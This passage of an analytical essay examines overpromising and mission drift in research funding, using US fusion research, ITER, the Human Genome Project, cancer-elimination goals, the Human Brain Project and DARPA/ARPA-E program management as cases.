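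The restructuring turned an energy program into a science program, but it was a deliberate reorientation rather than mission drift, whether or not it was a good decision. It followed a presidential panel, instructions from Congress and a public advisory meeting, and the department published a plan listing what it was giving up.

The earlier narrowing fits the definition of drift better. The program's goal was a technically and economically credible source of electricity. The department concentrated on one design whose economics many of its own scientists doubted, putting the target date ahead of that goal, and nobody with authority openly decided that this was acceptable. Merton would have recognised the timetable as a means that had become an end. The word "premature" is strong evidence because the department was describing its own conduct, though officials announcing a new strategy have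 a reason to criticise the old one.

The charge has limits, because tokamak research did serve the goal. Rowberg cites Princeton data showing that the fusion power produced in tokamaks rose nearly a trillionfold in about 30 years, so backing them was a reasonable bet. Congress could also see in each year's budget where the money went, but it did not get a plain statement that it could afford either the schedule or a range of designs, but probably not both.

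The new mission brought a milder problem. Congress continued to call practical fusion energy the ultimate goal, and Rowberg thinks it would probably never have funded the program so generously for the sake of plasma physics. Yet Michael Holland, who examined the fusion budget at the White House, told a meeting in 1999 that "scientific excellence is the critical performance measure that we look for". A program judged this way can do well for decades without getting nearer to a power plant. Dean complains that a 2001 National Research Council study claimed, without argument, that organising the program around scientific goals would also bring practical fusion soonest.

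Work that mattered only for power plants was the most at risk of neglect. The department's latest strategy still lists breeding fusion fuel and developing materials that can withstand fusion conditions among the critical gaps. A reactor needs both, but plasma physicists can do excellent work without them. The neglect was partial, since the 1996 plan slightly raised the materials budget, and the country had openly accepted some of it.

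### An energy goal again

Since 2025 the department has again set a target date for fusion. It published its new strategy in two parts, in October 2025 and June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Fusion* page. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, described the aim as commercial fusion energy by the mid-2030s. The same page also refers to a pilot plant in the mid-2030s, a more modest goal because a pilot plant need not sell electricity at a competitive price. The complete version, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026), takes its scientific priorities from a long-range plan that fusion researchers wrote in 2020. The department created an Office of Fusion in November 2025 to carry out the strategy, while the existing science office continues to run the research.

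The situation closely resembles that of 1980. The roadmap opens with a disclaimer that it does not commit the department to any level of funding. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget would cut fusion by roughly $40 million (Marshall, 2026, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*). The U.S. Department of Energy has requested $10 million for the new office: $4 million for salaries, $1 million for travel and $5 million for support services (*Office of Fusion FY 2027 Congressional Justification*). Congress may reject the cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee has released its draft of the energy and water bill, which has not yet passed (Defense Daily, *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*).

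Private money is the main difference from 1980. American fusion companies have attracted more than $10 billion, and they are pursuing different designs. In its account of the companies' plans for the late 2020s, the department names eight demonstration machines and describes only one as a tokamak. Two of the others use lasers, two are stellarators, which hold plasma in a twisted magnetic field, and one is a magnetic mirror, the approach whose large test facility the department shut down in the 1980s. Investors can be wrong, so this doesn't prove that the neglected designs will work, but it does suggest that the program gave up a lot by dropping them to protect a date.

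Because companies support the various designs, a shortage of public money is less likely to leave only one. The danger is now to the materials and fuel-breeding facilities that the department has taken on, which all the companies need but none has much reason to build for its rivals. If Congress pays for less than the roadmap requires, these facilities will be late, but the mid-2030s date can still stay in the strategy.

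### ITER's long wait

ITER, which the United States later rejoined, is under construction at Cadarache in southern France. It is an experiment and will not supply electricity. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула* gives ITER's 2024 schedule: research with hydrogen and deuterium from 2034, full magnetic energy in 2036, and deuterium and tritium fuel in 2039. American officials hope for commercial fusion several years before ITER, the world's largest tokamak, first burns the fuel that most power plants would use. The companies plan smaller machines, some with much stronger magnets, and do not need to wait for ITER, but they will have to solve the problems of a burning plasma without its results.

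ITER was originally scheduled to start experiments in the mid-2010s, and a later schedule moved the start to 2025. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* puts the total delay at about 18 years and the extra cost of the latest postponement at about €5 billion. It traces part of the trouble to leaks that tests found in late 2021 in the thermal shield, which protects the very cold magnets from heat. Stress from bending and welding the cooling pipes, combined with chlorine left from silver-plating, had cracked the metal. ITER's managers decided to replace about 23 kilometres of piping and had to lift out an already-installed section of the reactor.

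Assembly has gone better since. In July 2026, workers installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections almost six months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). By October, Europe had completed the last of its parts of the vessel that will hold the plasma (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). Managers now hope to install the final section in mid-2027 rather than December 2027. They must then weld the sections together and fit the inner components, some of which have yet to arrive.

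### Was it only the money?

Many fusion researchers answer criticism of the missed dates by saying that the program never got the money to meet them. The budgets support this. In 1979 the department told Congress what the program would cost, and Congress passed the 1980 Act but then provided less than half that amount. Rowberg, who had no stake in the program, accepts that a demonstration plant might have been running around the dates in the 1970s plans if the money had come. Dean goes further and thinks the Compact Ignition Tokamak would probably have achieved ignition by 2004. Neither claim can be tested now.

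More money alone may not have been enough. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission moved its estimate for a demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, while its fusion budget was rising fast. Congress funded the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor expecting it to show scientific breakeven, a Q of 1, yet by 2000 the best result in any tokamak running on deuterium and tritium was about 0.6. ITER's cracked pipes came from a manufacturing fault. ITER's earlier history supports the researchers more, since Dean says that mostly financial reasons kept the partners from moving from design to construction in the 1990s.

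Full funding would also have left open whether fusion power would be economical. The 1970s plan called for a series of increasingly large machines leading to one demonstration plant, which would almost certainly have been a tokamak because that design was so far ahead. Congress might have had its reactor by 2000 or 2010, but electricity companies might not have wanted to buy more.

The funding shortage explains why there was no plant, but managers were still responsible for how they planned around it. The department acknowledged in 1996 that for years it had kept its goals while budgets stayed flat or fell, "planning for increased funding, in the near future". Augustine's second committee made much the same complaint about NASA in 2009. By 1990 the fusion budget had been falling, after inflation, for most of a decade, so managers could no longer reasonably treat the shortage as a bad year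 that would pass. Yet that year the department made its deepest cuts to the alternatives and adopted a plan that depended on nearly doubling its budget.

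## Promises made to win funding

The fusion managers of 1990 promised a date that depended on money Congress had not given them. Other programs have promised benefits that no budget could have guaranteed, because the benefits also depended on drug companies, doctors, patients and undiscovered facts of nature.

These promises usually begin with competition for money. Legislators care more about cures than about data, so a program's leaders describe the benefit they hope will follow from the work, often with a date. Once the program is funded, journalists and legislators judge it by that benefit. As the date approaches, the leaders may redefine success, move the date, or switch to work that will produce results in time. Only the last necessarily changes the research, and it is drift if nobody openly decides on it.

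Leaders can overpromise without exaggerating. Suppose five teams apply to do a job that will take 20 years. Their honest estimates scatter around 20 years with a standard deviation of five. A funder who picks the shortest estimate will, on average, get a promise to finish in about 14 years. With ten teams, the figure drops to about 12. The winning team believes its estimate, but it won because that estimate was too short. In practice, teams also know that short estimates win, which makes the error larger.

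### What the genome project delivered

The Human Genome Project set out to read the 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA. Congress first funded planning in 1988, and the project officially began in October 1990 on a 15-year schedule. *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999) describes its early goals, which outsiders could check. One was a genetic map, a set of markers along the DNA that helps researchers trace a disease through a family and find roughly where the responsible gene lies. Researchers published the map a year early, with four to six times the detail the 1990 goals required.

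Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, also said in advance what would count as finishing. The sequence had to be at least 99.99% accurate, joined into long stretches, affordable, and free to anyone within 24 hours. In April 2003 the NIH's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which Collins directed, announced that the consortium had finished. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) gives the cost as $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than the $3 billion Congress had been told to expect, and puts completion two and a half years ahead of schedule. The sequence covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, but it still had almost 400 gaps that the technology of the time could not read reliably. Scientists did not publish a version without gaps until 2022.

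The institute was praising its own work, but anyone could download the sequence and test it. The managers could make this promise safely because the result depended mostly on things they controlled. They could buy machines, divide the DNA among laboratories and measure the error rate themselves.

### John's visit to the doctor in 2010

Collins made separate medical promises in the same 1999 lecture. He imagined John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol whose father had died at 48, visiting the doctor in 2010. John takes 15 genetic tests and learns that his genes multiply his risk of lung cancer by six and his risk of heart disease by two and a half. His doctor prescribes preventive drugs chosen to suit his genes, and the news about lung cancer persuades him to stop smoking.

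Collins warned that new drugs and gene therapies would generally take many more years. He also described a disease that should have made him more cautious in his predictions about John. Hereditary haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron, affects about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent. It seemed ideal for genetic screening because one mutation causes most cases and doctors can treat it by regularly drawing blood. But many people with the mutation never fall ill, and doctors could not tell from the test who would. Prediction was likely to be even harder for heart disease, which involves many genes as well as diet and smoking.

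The promises grew bolder the following year. On 26 June 2000, President Clinton announced the first survey of the genome at the White House and said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) recalls being somewhat embarrassed because the scientists had not yet published the paper. He thinks Clinton was wise to give no dates, but in 2000 Collins himself predicted "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years. The next year, in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) told doctors that genetic prediction of disease and of responses to drugs would become mainstream "in the next decade or so".

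### What had arrived

By 2010 Collins was director of the NIH. He described the consequences for clinical medicine as "modest" and wrote that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. He also found a slide from 2000 with six predictions for 2010, and judged that all of them had come true, with caveats. But the slide was an easier test than John's visit. The prediction that genetic tests would be available for a dozen conditions could come true without the tests making anyone healthier, and the prediction that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal could come true even if the medicine failed.

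Others judged the project by its medical promises. *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* (Wade, 2010), published in the New York Times, said the project's "primary goal" was to find the genetic roots of common diseases and then produce treatments, and that this remained largely elusive. The project's managers had nonetheless met every formal goal.

The most thorough published criticism is *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (Joyner and Paneth, 2019), which checks the 1999 lecture point by point. The summary below draws on its findings, Collins's own 2010 account, and later drug approvals.

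| Promise | By 2010 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests tell healthy people their risk of common diseases | On sale to the public, with limited power to predict | Scores combine many genes, but doctors still rely mainly on ordinary risk factors |
| Doctors match drugs to a patient's genes | Possible for more than a dozen drugs | Standard for some cancers, uncommon in most prescribing |
| Researchers turn genetic findings into drugs | Several cancer drugs | More cancer drugs, and effective drugs for cystic fibrosis |
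| Gene therapy | Largely stalled | Approved for some rare diseases, but not for the common ones |

The main reason for the disappointment was scientific and outside any manager's control. Many researchers had expected a few common gene variants to explain most of the risk of a common disease. To find them, they ran genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of large numbers of people with and without a disease. These studies linked diabetes, heart disease and depression to hundreds of variants each, but the variants for each disease together explained only a small part of its risk.

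John's case held up worst. Joyner and Paneth report that, since 1999, nobody has found a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six. Smoking multiplies that risk by 20 to 100, so John already had a much better reason to stop. A review of 18 studies also did not support the idea that telling people their genetic risks changes their behaviour.

Joyner and Paneth also found no effect of the genome project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health. That is a crude test, because a cure for a rare disease would barely change national figures. Their article also appeared just before some of the best results. In late 2019 the FDA approved Trikafta, a drug combination that greatly improves breathing for most people with cystic fibrosis. The genome project deserves only part of the credit, since Collins's laboratory and others had found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, before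 the project began.

Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease that the FDA approved in 2023, is better evidence for the project's defenders. It disables a genetic switch that stops adults from making the fetal form of haemoglobin, and genome-wide association studies had pointed researchers to that switch. Joyner and Paneth had complained that such studies had not filled drug companies' pipelines. They were right about the number of drugs, but Casgevy shows that such a study can lead to a treatment some 15 years later.

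Later forecasts gave later dates, though not always for the same thing. In 2010 Collins said in HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10* that most of the revolution lay ahead "in the next 10 to 20 years". *Precision Medicine in 2030* (Denny and Collins, 2021) set out seven ways in which medicine tailored to the individual would transform health care over the following decade. The complete transformation of treatment that Collins had expected by 2020 at the latest has not happened.

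### The case for promising boldly

Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?* points out that neither Clinton nor the researchers had promised everyone a cure by 2010. That is true, but Collins had described genetic prediction as part of an ordinary visit to the doctor by 2010. Stabroek News' *Ten years on genomic revolution only just starting* (2010) quotes Andrew Witty, then chief executive of the drug company Glaxo, as saying "the great mistake everybody made" was to think that decoding the genome would yield a drug. He thought it yielded components that would lead to drugs when combined with other things.

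The strongest evidence for the defence is how much easier research became. By Collins's estimate, the search for the cystic fibrosis gene cost $50 million and took several laboratories years. By 2010 a good graduate student with the right DNA samples could do the same work in a few days. Scientists knew fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 in 2003, according to NHGRI. The cost of sequencing fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. In 2003 the institute also called for technology that could sequence anyone's genome for less than $1,000, which, like the original sequence, was a target that engineers could work on directly. The price fell to about that level over the following decade and a half.

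Defenders also say that bold promises bring researchers together. Twenty sequencing centres in six countries did work together, and in 1996 they agreed to release their data quickly. But they coordinated around the sequence, which they could divide up and check against a common standard, and this did not depend on the promise about John.

It is harder to say whether the medical promises won the funding. Congress was paying for the project a decade before Collins described John, so his forecasts for specific dates cannot explain the original decision. Legislators probably hoped for medical benefits from the start, and the later forecasts may have helped win funding for later work, such as the map of common human genetic variation that researchers began in 2002.

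Collins also defended the forecasts with what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. This may be true of the genome, but anyone can use it to explain away every disappointing decade, much as Varmus's side could in the argument over cancer research.

### Ending cancer deaths by 2015

In early 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, the director of the National Cancer Institute, announced a goal of eliminating suffering and death due to cancer by 2015. From the beginning, he defined the goal more narrowly than most listeners would have guessed. In Miller's *2015* (2003), an interview on the institute's website, he explained that the goal was not to cure cancer but to eliminate some cancers and control the rest, so that patients could live with them as people live with diabetes.

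He argued that progress had become exponential, like a penny that doubles every day and is worth over $5 million by day 30. As evidence he cited the number of published papers on cancer, which had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. Those figures imply a doubling time of about nine years, far longer than the penny's one day. At that rate, there would be about two and a half times as many papers in 2015 as in 2003. The number of papers is also a poor measure of patients' survival.

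The Cancer Letter's *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003) records two editors pressing von Eschenbach on which treatments would end cancer deaths by 2015. He replied that scientists had already proved that drugs could prevent some cancers and that early detection worked, so he only needed more of both. The editors told him he was assuming a cure. He also said that the National Cancer Institute and the FDA were looking at ways to judge drugs by their effects on molecular pathways or markers, without waiting for evidence of survival. Such measures can speed up research when they track survival closely, as blood counts do in leukaemia, but they would also allow drugs to be approved without direct evidence that they reduced the deaths he had promised to end.

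The promise soon became part of the institute's requests for money. In his October 2003 budget, von Eschenbach (2003) wrote that America's families were depending on the institute to reach the goal, and added, "We will not fail!" In 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would cost to reach it by 2010 instead. In *Director's Update*, von Eschenbach (2005) estimated $4.2 billion over five years, on top of a budget of nearly $5 billion a year, and conceded that 2010 might not be fully achievable. More than 500,000 Americans were dying of cancer each year. At that rate, ending those deaths five years sooner would have saved about 2.5 million people for less than $1,700 each, a figure so low that it should have made everyone doubt the goal.

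Specter also questioned von Eschenbach at a hearing. *Alliteration And Prayer Were His Tools For Making Progress Possible For People* (Goldberg, 2006), a collection of von Eschenbach's remarks, reprints the exchange. This time the figure was about $600 million a year, or $3 billion over five years. When Specter asked whether the money would move the date to 2010, von Eschenbach said that it would speed up progress and close the gap. Specter replied that senators liked to have that kind of specificity.

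By early 2006 von Eschenbach was saying that the institute was still struggling to decide whether the date was 2014, 2015 or 2016, but that nobody questioned the goal itself. In the National Cancer Institute's *A Glimpse of Things to Come*, published that January, he described the commitment behind the goal as a pledge to speed up progress, which is much easier to keep. He had also been acting head of the FDA since September 2005, and Goldberg reports that by May 2006 he had stopped mentioning the goal in his FDA speeches. Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015, although the death rate had been falling since 1991.

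### Two moonshots

In January 2016 President Obama announced a Cancer Moonshot and put Vice President Joe Biden, who had lost a son to brain cancer, in charge. Its stated aim was to make a decade's worth of progress in five years. Nobody can check whether the program met this aim, because we don't know how much progress the decade would otherwise have brought. Congress provided $1.8 billion over seven years, and a panel of scientists recommended specific projects, including an atlas of how tumours develop and a network for testing immunotherapies. Like the genome project, these could be useful whether or not the program met its stated aim.

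Biden relaunched the Moonshot as president in February 2022 with a better target, to cut the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years. The government already measures that rate every year. Meeting the target would require an average fall of about 2.7% a year. The rate fell 34% between 1991 and 2023, or about 1.3% a year, and at that pace it would drop by only 28% in 25 years. The target was ambitious, but people could see from the start how much faster the rate would have to fall than it had before.

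The Moonshot's original money ran out in fiscal 2023, and Biden left office in January 2025, 22 years before the goal's deadline. Work that the Moonshot started continues inside the National Cancer Institute, but the White House campaign ended with his presidency. In April 2026 the institute's director, Anthony Letai, told researchers that its mission was unchanged and its funding strong. According to Fierce Biotech's *NCI leader Letai battles ‘misinformation’ to assure anxious researchers* (2026), he expected to fund about 11% of grant applications, a lower share than in past years. Congress had rejected a proposal to cut the institute's budget by more than a third. Letai said that the president, the health secretary and members of Congress "just want us to cure cancer", much the same wish that Nixon had expressed in 1971.

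### Simulating a human brain

The Human Brain Project had a more serious problem because its promise shaped what its scientists could work on. In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said researchers could build a detailed computer model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his project as one of two research flagships, each expected to cost about €1 billion over a decade.

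Many neuroscientists thought the simulation was premature because nobody knew enough about how brain cells connect or which details mattered. The dispute became public in 2014, when the leaders moved to drop research on cognition from the project's core. In July more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter that criticised the project's management and narrow approach and called for an independent review. They threatened to boycott the project if the Commission did not act. Several hundred more later signed the letter.

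A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015. The project replaced its small executive board, brought cognitive research back and focused more on tools that other scientists could use. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a whole human brain, at a cost of about €600 million. It left brain atlases, simulation software and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, which neuroscientists can use whether or not they believe in Markram's original plan.

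The 2015 change was a reorientation, because an outside committee argued for it in public and the Commission accepted it. The earlier narrowing came closer to drift. The project's broader purpose was to understand the brain, but its leaders were giving up research on cognition to protect a simulation that might not have explained much even if it had worked.

### Which promises did harm

The Human Brain Project is the clearest evidence of harm to research. Its leaders promised a particular technical result before anyone knew whether it was possible, and they had the power to move money away from work that did not contribute to it. American fusion managers similarly cut other designs to keep to a target date for a power plant.

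The 2015 cancer target probably did more damage to the institute's credibility than to its research. Von Eschenbach reorganised the institute's leadership around his slogan of "discovery, development and delivery", but he also said that investigators' own ideas would continue to drive the work. There is little evidence that he moved large sums to meet the date. According to Goldberg, scientists considered the goal irresponsible. A director who has to retreat from such a claim is less likely to be believed when he requests funding for an achievable goal.

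It is harder to show that the genome promises did harm. Joyner and Paneth say that the NIH has given genomics priority over obesity, mental illness, opioid addiction and pollution. That would be serious harm, but they do not measure how much money moved or estimate what it would have achieved elsewhere. In *Precision medicine*, published alongside Joyner and Paneth's article, Rosen and Zeger (2019) argue for the field partly by citing nearly $1 trillion of annual waste in American health care, much of it from poorly informed decisions. This waste is a good reason to want better information about patients, but the information need not be genetic.

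Clinton's undated promise probably did little harm to the research, because no manager had to meet it. But it gave Congress no way to tell whether the work was succeeding. A date solves that problem only if the people who set it will still be answerable when it arrives, and if they can miss it without losing their funding. Otherwise, as the date approaches, a manager has good reason to do what von Eschenbach did and start talking about the pace of progress.

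## DARPA's short appointments and program endings

Officials who promise a result by a distant date have often left by the time that date arrives. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the American military, plans for these departures. It hires program managers for three to five years and gives their programs fixed end dates, so results should come soon enough for someone to judge them.

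The Defense Department created DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to prevent similar surprises. By 2018 the agency was spending about $3 billion a year through roughly 100 managers. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) traces the "ARPA model" to the agency's administrative freedom and to the power of these managers, who design programs, choose the teams and can end their funding.

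### One program from start to finish

The program described here is invented because DARPA lets very few outsiders study its records, but its steps follow the practice that Azoulay and colleagues describe. Each step makes drift harder in at least one way, though DARPA does not present the steps as defences against drift.

Suppose a battery engineer leaves her company to manage a DARPA program for four years. The agency can hire her quickly and pay her well because it is exempt from the usual civil service rules. She will then return to industry or a university, so she has little reason to spend her career defending the program. This weakens one part of the program's constituency, the officials whose jobs depend on it. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) makes a related point about ARPA-E, the Department of Energy agency modeled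 on DARPA. Managers who cannot stay for a whole career have no career reason to build a record of safe choices, which should make them more willing to back hard problems.

The engineer spends her first months asking officers what their troops lack and bringing together scientists who might supply it. She learns that soldiers on a three-day patrol carry eight kilograms of batteries, and that no company is developing lighter ones because the military market is too small. She works backwards from the lighter battery to the research it requires. Starting from what soldiers need reduces the streetlight effect, though the scientists she consults will still tend to recommend what they know.

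Before the program can start, she must answer eight questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* still presents them as the test for every proposed program. She must explain without jargon what she is trying to do, and say how people do it today and what limits them, what is new in her approach, and who would care if it succeeded. She must also give the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success.

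She might answer that she wants to halve the weight of a patrol's batteries in three years for $30 million. The mid-term exam is to build a cell that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as today's, and the final exam is for a patrol to run its radios for three days on four kilograms of batteries. The questions guard against promises made to win funding, because her director can see the benefit, cost, date and test together and ask whether they are consistent.

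Actual programs can be just as specific. In 2010 ARPA-E offered $35 million for electric car batteries that would store more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour. A typical lithium-ion system then cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour. The agency funded ten teams.

At the NIH, a panel of outside scientists would score the battery proposals. The DARPA manager may ask for opinions, but she recommends the teams herself, without needing a panel's approval. She can therefore fund an approach that established battery scientists dislike, which makes tractability substitution less likely. She picks teams working on three rival chemistries, so the program does not depend on a single design, unlike American fusion research, which came to rely on one. Managers also assemble teams. When Robert Taylor commissioned the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, he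 chose a group that included Bolt, Beranek and Newman over the much larger Raytheon because he thought it was a better cultural fit. This freedom also means fewer people can question a manager's favourites.

The teams report every quarter. After 18 months they face a go/no-go milestone, a result they must reach by a set date to keep their funding. Two teams miss it, so the program manager ends their contracts and gives the money to the others. This stops a project from continuing merely because people have come to depend on it.

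In the final year she looks for someone to take over the battery, such as an Army office that buys equipment or a contractor that could make it. If nobody wants it, she learns that success in the laboratory was a poor proxy for usefulness to soldiers. Nobody at the National Cancer Institute had the job of checking mouse tumours in the same way.

Her term then ends, and so does the program. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* describes its programs as fixed-term. A successor who wants more battery research has to propose a new program and answer the eight questions again, which makes it harder for a constituency like the Space Shuttle's to form. Managers' terms are flexible, however. Joshua Elliott, whose interview appears in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, managed programs there from 2017 to 2023.

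### How often projects really end

The best figures on this kind of management come from ARPA-E, which Congress authorised in 2007 and first funded in 2009. For the National Academies' review *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed the agency's internal records through 2015. Every quarter, ARPA-E's managers, called program directors, rated each project green if it was meeting its milestones, yellow if it had missed some but could recover, and red if it had missed a go/no-go milestone and might not recover.

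| Rating in one quarter | Red in the next | Yellow in the next | Green in the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red ratings improved within three months, which is a good reason not to end a project automatically when it misses a milestone. In practice, directors rarely ended projects early. The assessment reports that they terminated 25 of 440 completed projects, or 6%. Elsewhere, the same chapter gives a total of only 234 projects completed by the end of 2015, and if that is right, the share is 11%. On average, projects received an extra $200,000 and six more months.

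Directors changed the milestones much more often. At least 45% of projects had one added or deleted, and the share with any milestone change is probably higher because the database did not reliably record changes to a milestone's target or date. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why and might lower its target, postpone it or drop it. Such changes make sense in research, where a team may learn that the original target was misguided, but they could also let a director excuse a failing project. ARPA-E did not systematically record the reasons for changes, so the analysis cannot show how often directors did this.

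*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that directors adjusted projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or schedule the directors cut also produced fewer short-term results than projects of similar final size. Directors may have been good at spotting weak projects, or the cuts may have caused some of the shortfall. Either way, directors acted on poor performance, which grant-making officials seldom do once they have awarded the money.

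The evidence on choosing teams is more favourable to the model. ARPA-E collects outside reviews but does not have to follow them, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare its choices with a ranking by review score. That ranking would have rejected about half of the projects ARPA-E funded. Among proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to choose those that reviewers disagreed about. On short-term measures, the projects that the ranking would have rejected did as well as the other funded projects.

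This suggests that a funder can support proposals that reviewers dislike without an obvious loss, although the comparison cannot show what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved. The NIH's exploratory grants changed the rules for applicants but kept peer review, and they were about as concentrated on well-studied genes as its usual grants. Letting one person choose proposals may therefore matter more than inviting bold applications.

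Most of this evidence comes from one small group. Azoulay and Fuchs served on the National Academies committee, and Goldstein and Kearney consulted for it. Kearney has since worked for an investment firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E. These ties do not make the figures wrong, but few other researchers have had the data to check them.

### Managers who fund former employers

DARPA's managers often come from the companies and universities that seek its funding. To find out whether managers favour old colleagues, Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025) used freedom of information requests to obtain records of DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019. In their preliminary draft, *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, they combined these records with data on patents, later Defense Department contracts and managers' biographies. They counted a recipient as "connected" if a manager who funded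 it had previously worked or studied there, and kept counting it as connected in later projects.

Connected recipients received 28% more money a year on average. Where the researchers could match patents to a project's field, connected recipients had "1.2 times more" patent applications, and their patents drew more citations. They also won 11% to 26% more relevant Defense Department contracts. The patent advantage persisted after the researchers adjusted for each recipient's earlier patents, citations and DARPA funding, but it did not appear in projects that were already under way when the recipient first became connected. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that managers know things about their former employers that the public record does not show, and that the benefit of this knowledge outweighs any favouritism.

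The conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The main comparison does not adjust for the size of the current grant, so some of the extra patents may come from the extra money. Patents are also a weak proxy for military usefulness, though the contract data partly make up for this. The draft compares connected recipients with unconnected ones, so it cannot show whether short-term managers choose better than career officials would.

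The draft also shows a limit of short appointments. The 20 largest recipients got about half of DARPA's money, and their connected projects were no more inventive than the average. The term limit prevents officials from becoming a permanent constituency, but it doesn't stop the same large contractors from winning grants under successive managers, some of whom previously worked for them.

### No test of the term limit itself

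None of these studies isolates the effect of term limits. All program directors at ARPA-E serve limited terms, so researchers have no permanent directors there to compare them with. Azoulay and colleagues list the length of directors' terms among the features that agencies could easily vary and evaluate.

The closest evidence is the National Academies' analysis of what happened to ARPA-E projects when their directors left. In that analysis, 70% of projects had at least one change of director. A director can spend up to 18 months of a three-year term designing a program. If the design takes the full 18 months and the projects then last three years, the director leaves when they are half finished. Changes of director were not related to whether ARPA-E ended a project early or to its final rating. Projects that changed director were more likely to lead to a patent application.

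This result is reassuring about continuity, but it does not show that changing directors helped. The analysis adjusted for each project's planned length, but directors often granted extensions, which gave a project more time both to change director and to file a patent. The analysis also did not test the supposed benefit of term limits, that directors who must leave choose harder problems and defend failing programs less. To test this, an agency could randomly assign directors three-year or six-year terms, then compare how risky their projects were and how often the directors ended them. The agency would need many more directors than ARPA-E's 15 or so to learn much.

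### Where the design breaks down

An agency loses knowledge when its staff leave often. A new manager may not know why an approach failed eight years earlier, and the person who knows may now work for a company that wants a contract. ARPA-E relies partly on contractors to pass knowledge from one director to the next. In August 2026 the National Academies published a second evaluation of the agency. Lowry (2026) writes in the report's announcement, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, that the committee wants ARPA-E to communicate more about what it learned from projects that missed their milestones. A record of these lessons is especially necessary for an agency that replaces its staff every few years.

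Departures also weaken accountability. Azoulay and colleagues note that a program's success or failure does not necessarily affect its director's next job, because the director has usually left before the results are known. Reputation among fellow scientists provides some discipline, but it also gives directors reason to care about what their field admires, which may not be what the mission needs.

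The hand-over fails if nobody is waiting for the result. DARPA has the armed forces as a customer, though they now account for only a small fraction of the demand for technologies such as computer chips. ARPA-E has no comparable customer. In 2010 it started a program on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants, and the Department of Energy's fossil fuel office later took up 3 of the 15 projects. That is a respectable rate for risky research, but the other 12 had to find money elsewhere. The first National Academies committee concluded that ARPA-E should rethink its team that helps researchers bring their technology to market.

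The model also depends on a small supply of people who know a technical field well, are willing to leave a good job for a few years, and are bold enough to back unpopular ideas. A mediocre manager with DARPA's powers can waste a whole program, while a mediocre official who follows a panel's ranking does limited harm. The 2026 committee found that ARPA-E's hiring had shifted towards people late in their careers and from national laboratories, and that a large majority of its directors had never worked at a start-up. Such directors may be excellent, but narrower hiring will make the agency's choices more like those of the field it is meant to challenge.

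Short milestones can bring back the tractability substitution that the rest of the design discourages. Suppose one battery team has a 10% chance of meeting the soldiers' need and a 90% chance of passing the mid-term exam. Another has a 40% chance of meeting the need, but its chemistry is slow to develop, so it has only a 20% chance of passing on time. Suppose also that passing is independent of meeting the need. If the manager enforces the exam, the first team has a 9% chance of succeeding and the second 8%. If she let both continue, the second would be four times as likely to succeed as the first. Teams that understand this will propose the fast chemistry from the start.

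Azoulay and colleagues cite similar evidence that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that lets them change direction freely, published more high-impact papers than comparable scientists whose NIH grants fixed their aims in advance. Azoulay and colleagues still defend the ARPA model, arguing that the manager does the exploring by choosing the subject and the mix of teams.

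This only works if the manager can measure progress. Azoulay and colleagues limit the model to missions with quantifiable goals, and suggest that the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionise understanding of the brain, may not fit. The same limit would apply to any funder who copied the model for AI alignment.

### DARPA's own changes of direction

DARPA has changed its purpose several times. It ran military space research until NASA took over around 1960, then turned to high-risk technology. In the 1960s its managers had great freedom and mostly backed talented people.

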